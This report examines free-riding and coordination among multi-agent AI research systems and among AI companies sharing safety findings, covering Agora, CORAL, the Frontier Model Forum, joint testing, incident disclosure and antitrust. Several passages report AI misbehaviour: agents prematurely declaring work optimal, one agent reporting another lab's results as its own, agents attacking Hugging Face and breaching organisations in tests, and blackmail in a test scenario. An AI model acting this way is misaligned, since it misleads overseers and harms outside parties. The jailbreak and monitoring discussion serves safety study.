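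Both agents noticed the overlap, and the second posted a note claiming the next feature. But the first had last checked the notes before that claim appeared, so it built the same feature too. Both versions scored 9.79. The two agents had duplicated two pieces of work within 13 minutes. CORAL still recorded both duplicates as improvements, because it compared each with the version it was built from.

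The agents could learn from the notes what others had finished, but could not reliably tell what others were about to do. The five companies had the same problem when none of them knew whether a rival had already begun a study.

In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' system, an agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all results so far and assigns a specific experiment to each of three Workers. A Worker sees only its assignment, its current program and feedback on its last attempt. The paper calls the agents stateless because they don't remember earlier conversations. The surrounding software keeps the record and builds new instructions for them each time. For one task, the Advisor's instructions allow at most one Worker to make small adjustments and require the others to attempt larger changes, which sets a minimum amount of exploration.

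To test the assignments, the researchers restarted the system from saved points and withheld the Advisor's instructions from the Workers. Each restart used another 100 million tokens, and the figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task | Starting score | With assignments | Without assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cycles (lower is better), early | 1,218 | 1,192.3 (2.5) | 1,195.0 (2.6) |
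| Processor cycles, later | 1,197 | 1,170.0 (14.2) | 1,182.3 (8.1) |
| XML program (higher is better), early | 16.12 | 18.78 (0.92) | 16.54 (0.33) |
| XML program, later | 17.69 | 20.13 (0.20) | 18.85 (0.12) |

Assignments clearly helped with the XML program, but on the cycle-reduction task, which Qu and colleagues had also used, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Judging from the logs, the XML results may differ because Workers duplicated each other's work. In one round, the Advisor proposed three different features, but the Workers never saw the proposals, so all three built the same feature and none of their versions beat the starting score.

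However, the Workers without assignments couldn't see one another's work either, so the experiment compares assigned agents with isolated ones and gives little evidence about whether assignments beat shared notes. Zhang, Ji and colleagues did run CORAL on the cycle-reduction task with the same number of tokens, and it averaged 1,350 cycles against 1,112 for their system. But each CORAL agent also carries on one long conversation, and in one run most of the agents eventually declared their solutions optimal and stopped working. The long conversations could explain the difference as easily as the assignments could.

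Larger teams finished the cycle-reduction task faster but found solutions only about as good as a single Worker's. With a billion tokens in total, one Worker reached 1,109 cycles in 98 hours, three reached 1,112 in 39 hours, and fifteen reached 1,107 in 15 hours. Three Workers beat one on three of four programming tasks, but each arrangement ran only once and the results varied widely. On one task, one Worker scored 14.8, three scored 45.2, and seven scored 18.1.

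The Advisor's assignments work like a rota, except that the Advisor changes them as results come in. It uses about half a percent of the tokens or less. Unlike companies sharing a rota, the Workers don't need to be threatened into taking their turns, because they have nothing to gain by refusing. The arrangement does require an Advisor that can tell which experiments are worth trying, and all the tasks in this study had an automatic score to guide it.

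### Credit and neglected work

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose their own work and tries to influence their choices through what they see. It stores every result, hypothesis, failure and check as an entry in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of code. Each entry names its author and the earlier entries it builds on.

An entry earns 5 points for each contribution by another account that builds directly on it. When another account tries to reproduce the result, the entry gains 20 points if the attempt confirms it, gains 10 if the attempt partially confirms it, and loses 20 if the attempt fails. An agent's extensions of its own work earn no points. A result that three other accounts extend and one confirms therefore scores 35.

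A second formula recommends what to work on next. In its basic form with the default settings, it ranks an entry by

100*Q* + 15 × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)) + 50 / √(1 + *k*).

*Q* is the entry's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *N* is the number of follow-up contributions in the project, *n* is how many of those other accounts have built on this entry, and *k* is the number of entries with nearly the same description. The second term comes from the upper confidence bound rule for bandits and favours entries with few follow-ups. The third term favours unusual ideas.

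Suppose a project has 1,000 follow-ups. The best result, with 200 follow-ups and 99 near-copies, scores 100 + 2.8 + 5 = 107.8. A result that ranks above only 70% of the others but has no follow-ups or near-copies scores 70 + 39.4 + 50 = 159.4, so Agora would send an agent to it first. Agora also lists leading results separately, for agents that choose to refine them.

Thirteen agents used the system for nearly twelve days. Their task was to set the internal values of a small language model using 141 other models, without any training. They made 1,703 contributions and lowered the model's error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte of text. A conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0.

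The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98% of that improvement. By the sixth day, more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar ideas, and progress had almost stopped. The researchers then introduced the recommendations and the display of crowded and neglected areas. They also instructed eight agents to prefer unusual ideas whenever one group held more than 30% of the activity.

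Within hours, an agent got its first useful result from a part of the model the others had barely touched, and another used it to set a new record. The best score fell from about 1.904 before the change to 1.899 by the end. This drop is several times the variation between types of hardware, but only about 0.3% of the total improvement. The agents also chose every change using the same 200 test texts. Because the display and the instructions changed together, we can't tell from this run which of them mattered. An instruction to avoid popular ideas might have worked as well without any record of who contributed what.

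The measure of crowding was also somewhat arbitrary. At the system's default threshold for grouping similar descriptions, the largest group would have held about 8% of the activity instead of more than a third, so the 30% rule wouldn't have applied.

Agora's agents received nothing for their points, and the formula that recommends work doesn't use the points. The agents shared their results because they were instructed to. So although the points resemble the credit that rewards scientists for publishing early, or a finder's share that takes nothing away from copiers, it is untested whether credit makes agents search more.

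If a developer did reward the points, some weaknesses would matter more. Two accounts could raise each other's scores, since the rule excludes only an account's own follow-ups. A tiny adjustment to someone's result adds as many points to it as a major advance would. Confirming a result gives points to its author, not to the agent that checked it, so checking would have the second-order free-rider problem. In this run, agents posted 165 checks anyway and reported no failures. Most were easy to pass, because the same code on the same hardware always gives the same score.

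A record of finished work also doesn't solve the problem of the duplicate XML features. Agora lets agents post work in progress, but eight agents that shared a machine could also check directly by listing one another's running programs. Several of them chose an experiment after seeing what the others were running.

### Competing for a budget

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose organising thousands of agents like human science. They argue that a central planner would have to know in advance which questions will be productive. Their alternative is to decide only which proposals receive computing power.

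A human "mayor" publishes a call for proposals that states a broad aim, a budget and a time limit. Permanent agents called principal investigators, who belong to different labs, either send a proposal or explain why they decline. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and a third whether it is bold enough. The best proposals receive grants, and each funded investigator directs a group of about a hundred agents. Unspent money goes back to the pool.

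Several features are meant to keep the search varied. Some principal investigators have instructions to avoid approaches others have taken, some to extend promising work, and some to challenge published results. Labs also present their results at intervals instead of immediately, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone knows which is ahead.

In a system with about 10,000 agents, labs submitted roughly 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. The first aim was to improve the initial training of language models. The labs converged on "growth", building a model from a smaller trained one. One lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. Another lab proposed to rebuild the experiment with that computing included, and reported the same quality as ordinary training with about 30% less computing. Other labs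 that tested the claim didn't all agree, so the mayor opened a new call to settle it. The papers have had no external review.

Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner might not have seen that accounting was the problem. They haven't yet tested this or compared their system with a planner or an unorganised group given the same computing power. The closest evidence they cite comes from Liu and colleagues, whose network of 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget. The convergence on growth also shows that varied roles don't guarantee a varied search, although a later call without a stated aim drew proposals on other topics.

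Grants resemble prizes, but the money comes before the work. A common fund would pay for the follow-up study that none of the five companies would run alone, because the fund counts the benefit to all of them. A prize could also cover the cost, but the company would have to spend its own money first and would lose it if the study failed. With a grant, the fund takes that risk, so the company loses no money if the result is negative. The fund can also pay companies to test each other's claims. Proposals for these tests compete for grants like any others, which avoids the problem that Agora's points would have.

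The fund limits which agents get computing power but not which can read the findings, so losing applicants can still learn from the winners' papers. This avoids the waste of withholding findings that everyone can use at once, but it requires judges who can tell from a proposal whether the research will be good. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other judges did, and Asaria and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too harsh or the proposals too timid. If the panel adds the scores, taking 12 points off every proposal doesn't change which ones are funded, so the judge helps bold research only if it scores bold proposals higher than cautious ones.

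Applying also takes an agent very little effort. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, and the panel had to read them all. The rules covered only the resources that the designers had thought of. In one funded project, an agent looked through the list of programs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and reported that experiment's results. A system that rewards past success would have credited the agent's lab with work it never did.

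### Choosing cooperative models

Instead of changing the rules, a developer could also choose models that cooperate well. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests whether economic games can identify such models. In the study, 41 freely downloadable models played six games, then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Another language model graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

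The table shows the estimated change in each grade when a model shows one standard deviation more of a behaviour, after allowing for the model's size, its scores on three standard tests and the other games:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| More given to the group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
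| More taken from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| More taken from a common resource, with fines | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| More taken from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

The table only partly supports Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that cooperative behaviour in games predicts better reports. In the public goods game, the closest of the six games to the standard model of free-riding, more generous models wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the first game wrote slightly more accurate reports but got worse grades otherwise.

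Only the last behaviour goes in the same direction for all three grades, and it isn't a simple measure of selfishness, because each player in that game has to take something from the pool to do good work, and the quality of a group's output depends on every member. Under the game's formula, both groups of five fail if everyone takes 5 units and succeed if everyone takes 6, so taking less than 6 doesn't help anyone and taking more is wasteful.

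The large figures for the two common-resource games may also be unreliable. They nearly cancel out, so an AI model that took one standard deviation more in both games would have a quality grade only 0.13 higher. This often happens when two measurements are so alike that the analysis can't separate their effects. Although the analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, each model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its combinations, so there are only 41 separate cases to learn from. The formula for the grades doesn't account for differences between models that the other measurements miss, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small.

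Kumar and colleagues report an association and don't claim that cooperativeness causes better reports. They recommend the games as a quick screening test, because playing all six once takes about a minute and a half, compared with ten minutes for one scientific report. But a reliable profile requires playing them about 20 times, which takes half an hour. A developer with one task in mind could use that half hour to run the task three times and see how well the team does.

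## What AI companies share about safety in practice

A developer that runs a group of research agents can read every note they write, but an AI company sees only what its rivals choose to reveal. The largest American developers have a private channel for sharing some safety findings, and two of them have tested each other's models. Several also publish a good deal of research. Outsiders can count the publications, but they can't tell which companies contribute findings to the private channel and which only receive them.

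### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

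- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. The main example is jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques for getting round those safeguards.
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, together with information about who might make them.
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

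All three categories describe dangers. A new training method that made models more honest would fall outside them unless it fixed a flaw on the list. Members have still exchanged some remedies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

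The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 briefing, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all for safety or security. A member may use jailbreaks shared by a rival to test its own model or strengthen its safeguards, but not to improve the product in other ways. This restriction should reduce what a company loses by disclosing a finding. However, it is hard to enforce because a model that resists more jailbreaks is also easier to sell.

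The public knows most about an exchange that concerns rivals outside the forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a company copy abilities without doing the original research. According to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to a memo in which it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers.

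In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a cheap imitation can take customers from all of them. A company gives up little by warning the others about a copying attempt, so this exchange is weak evidence that members would share a finding if doing so meant giving up a lot and mainly helped a direct competitor.

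The Frontier Model Forum also shares some of its work publicly. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, and is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The rating combines how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. A company that receives a rated report from a rival can decide how urgently to respond without repeating all the work of checking the finding. This helps only if different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and the forum is still testing whether they do.

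### Who contributes and who only receives

The forum's public statements leave out most of the information needed to identify free-riders. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. Later updates describe the kinds of information that members exchange, but not how many items were shared, who contributed them or how long after discovery they were shared.

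Meserole testified that all six members are party to the agreement, but a member can be party to it without contributing anything. If the members had shared 120 jailbreaks, each might have supplied 20, or one might have supplied them all. The forum reports that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. Five members issued statements supporting the jailbreak ratings and Meta didn't, though a company can contribute without issuing a statement.

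Members may know more than outsiders do. If each can see what the others submit, the fear of losing future contributions could sustain the exchange, as long as members notice lapses soon enough. But a company that submits nothing may have found nothing, and its partners can't easily tell whether it is withholding findings. The forum could publish the number of findings from each member and the typical delay before sharing without revealing how a jailbreak works. Publishing the count would, however, give members a reason to submit trivial findings.

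Several leading developers are outside the agreement, including xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. In February 2026 the forum planned a trial exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and it was still working on the trial in May. Non-members may share through other channels. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026), xAI is one of five companies that voluntarily let a US government centre test their models before release. These tests give the government information, but rivals benefit only if someone passes on the results.

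### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, they gave each other access to versions with fewer safeguards than usual. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tried to answer far more questions but also made up more answers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance was probably between the two.

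A company tends to test for failures it has already thought of, so a rival's tests can reveal ones it has missed. The company may want to hide those failures to protect its reputation, but the rival does not have that reason to hide them. When two companies test each other's models, each can also easily see whether the other has done its part.

Felstead points out that the tests covered only models that were already public. Testing before release would leave more time to fix problems, but it would also show a competitor how capable the next model was. Even access to public models led to a dispute shortly after the tests, when Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Both companies still said they planned to expand joint testing.

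### Published research

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has the newest count of safety publications by company. It covers nine companies and counts technical research relevant to extreme risks, such as tests for dangerous abilities and methods for examining a model's internal workings. It leaves out research that mainly makes models more capable.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
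|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 90% of the total, so they are clearly producers. The nine companies published 24 pieces of research in the first five months of 2026, compared with 41 in all of 2025, so there is no sign of a general decline in publishing.

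The zeros are harder to interpret, because a company may do no safety research or may do some and keep it private. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products. The count also gives a minor paper as much weight as one that changes how every company trains its models, and it omits Amazon and Microsoft, two of the forum's six members.

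Companies can also contribute to safety research without publishing papers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai release many of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outside researchers can use the weights to study the models directly and write safety papers of their own. Open weights also make it easier for attackers to remove safeguards. Other companies fund outside research. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute had created for independent research.

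Some findings appear only in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and their results. OpenAI used one to report that it had accidentally graded some models on their written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI fixed the process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Other companies can easily check their own training for the same mistake. Safety frameworks are less useful for sharing findings because they describe how a company plans to manage risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

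Companies also publish reports about people who misuse their models. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of these users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Other companies can use such a report to see how attacks are changing. But a private warning is more useful for stopping a particular attacker, because a user banned by one company can move to another's model the same day, and this report came out in June 2026, when the oldest cases were more than a year old.

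### How long disclosure takes

Incidents in 2026 show how long AI companies can go without the details of a rival's failure that might also affect them. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first time a leading AI company verifiably lost control of one of its models in a formal test.

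According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended and 37 days after OpenAI identified the likely source.

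In the first week, OpenAI didn't yet know about its agents' role, so it wasn't withholding that information. After 20 July, it knew much more than its rivals. A thorough investigation takes time, but a company about to run a similar test needs a brief warning more than a full report. Such a warning could go through the forum's private channel, although outsiders can't check whether one did.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents after a longer delay. On 30 July it revealed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic could have known for several months at most, but the dates don't show how much of the delay came from late detection and how much from late disclosure.

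### The dispute over withheld research

Outsiders can't count unpublished research, so the evidence that companies withhold it comes mostly from employees and journalists. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work goes unpublished. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo wasn't specific to safety. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become more cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind's safety publications fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but 7 had already appeared in the first five months of 2026.

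Safety knowledge is more clearly a commercial advantage in the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why companies in that industry rarely share crash data, and concluded that they partly want to keep what they have learned about safety as a competitive edge. Their customers care a great deal about crashes, so the closest parallel in AI is research on everyday reliability rather than rare disasters.

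Concern about reputation can discourage companies from publishing a finding even when it has no commercial use. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario, and much of the news coverage treated this as a defect specific to Claude. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in other developers' models. When only one company publishes a bad result, customers compare it with rivals that have published nothing. If all companies published results from the same test, the comparison would be fairer, and publishing a bad result would do each company less harm.

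Dual use is a good reason to tell only the affected companies about a working jailbreak. It is a weaker reason to withhold a method for detecting deception, unless the method also shows how to avoid detection. Some research also stays private because the result is minor or nobody has time to write it up.

Some people argue that companies gain by sharing, because publication builds a reputation and other researchers may improve the work. Secrecy may also be short-lived, because a rival can make the same discovery. Suppose being the only company with a remedy is worth 1 unit a month, and publishing it first would earn credit worth 4 units. If rivals would find the remedy in three months, secrecy is worth only 3 units, so the company gains more by publishing. If they would need a year, secrecy is worth 12 units, and the company gains more by keeping the remedy to itself. Companies therefore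 have the strongest reason to hide the findings that rivals would take longest to reproduce, which are often the ones that would help rivals most.

### Antitrust law and safe harbours

Companies have also cited antitrust law as a reason for caution. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of legal action can deter even collaborations that a court would allow.

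The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. In his 2025 paper, Felstead considers four ways of pausing development after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, which Alaga and Schuett had set out in 2023:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A company decides to pause by itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could call it a restriction of output |
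| Each company promises a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Similar, though an independent auditor and fixed tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Sharing technical findings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing information about cyber threats in a properly designed way. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing AI threats and vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about the pace of development or release dates. By this standard, a jailbreak should be easy to share. A report that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon is more delicate, because it also reveals to competitors how capable the model is.

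A safe harbour protects companies from some or all legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Felstead suggests extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. The act also limits damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for safety. Congress could also create an exemption for AI safety information like the one it passed for cybersecurity in 2015.

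The enforcement agencies could give companies some reassurance without new legislation. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. They asked for comments on replacement guidelines in early 2026, but according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, they had not issued any after the comment period closed in May. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance.

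Current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging". But he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more willing to issue new ones.

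Anthropic and OpenAI have different kinds of cooperation in mind when they seem to disagree about whether AI companies need an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked on 12 September for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver for that work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Both could be right, because jointly limiting the pace of development is much closer to restricting output than sharing safety findings is.

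Congress may settle part of the question. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In September 2026, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported that legislators had added the exemption to the annual defence bill.

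The officials have the better case on findings that companies can share individually. The forum has run its exchange since March 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law may discourage a joint pause or tests of unreleased models, but it hardly explains why a company keeps a remedy secret, because publishing it requires no agreement with anyone.

The worry about "moats" is more serious when leading companies set standards together. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, argues in InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) that calls for stricter safety could help the leaders keep their advantage by letting them write the rules for everyone else. A closed exchange of safety findings also helps the leaders, because it leaves smaller companies with less safe products. Opening the exchange to more companies would reduce that problem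 and make the technology safer.

### Duties to report incidents

Governments can require companies to report incidents instead of relying on them to volunteer. The main duties for developers of the most advanced models are as follows:

| Law | Applies from | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | The European AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
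| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

These duties replace only part of what voluntary sharing could provide. The reports go to governments, so rivals learn from them only if officials pass on the lessons. California's office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, beginning in 2027. If a company reported a failure in March, its competitors might not read about it until the following January, and the summary might not be detailed enough to help them.

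The duties also cover only serious incidents. California, for example, requires developers to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, although a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better, and that too many minor reports could hide the important ones. Its members would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow definitions. The argument is reasonable for small anomalies, but much weaker for a near miss that could have been a disaster.

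The forum also warns against rules under which sharing a finding with other companies would trigger a duty to report it. Suppose a company expects to gain 2 by taking part in a private exchange, but sharing a particular finding would oblige it to file a report and lose 3. It would keep the finding to itself, and neither the government nor its rivals would learn about it. If the company had to report the finding whether or not it shared it, sharing would not add to its loss. The duty to report should therefore depend on what happened, regardless of whom the company told.

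A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't make the company discover it sooner. The Future of Life Institute describes a system OpenAI uses to monitor the full histories of its internal coding agents, but found no public plan for monitoring internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. A company that monitors its agents closely will probably have more incidents to report than one that doesn't, and may therefore look less safe. Unless regulators require a minimum level of monitoring, companies could avoid filing reports by not looking for incidents.

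### Safety as a global public good

A report to California doesn't help a developer in France or China unless somebody passes it on. This is one reason some policy writers call AI safety a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that countries, like companies, are tempted to free-ride on one another's safety work. The same reasoning has supported public funding and international agreements on climate change and disease control.

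A low risk of an AI disaster is a public good, because nobody can stop any country from benefiting from it. A group such as the forum can keep an unpublished remedy from outsiders, which makes the remedy a club good, even though withholding it may harm the group's own members.

Suppose a disaster would cost each of the forum's six members 100, and a remedy would reduce an outside company's chance of causing one from 2% to 1%. Giving the outsider the remedy would then be worth 1 to each member, or 6 in total. If the member that holds the remedy would lose 3 in sales by giving it away, that member will keep it, even though sharing it would leave the six members better off by 3 in total.

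Safety methods are harder to share when they also make AI systems more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". A government may want other countries to have safer AI but not the added capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a shared responsibility could let the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems avoid their own responsibilities.

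A powerful state may gain enough from safety to provide some of it without waiting for others. Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group". The United States, for example, could reduce a risk that every country faces by enforcing strict standards on its own developers. But those standards wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba when they build models in China, and Blomquist and colleagues caution that powerful states acting without coordination could still intensify the race.
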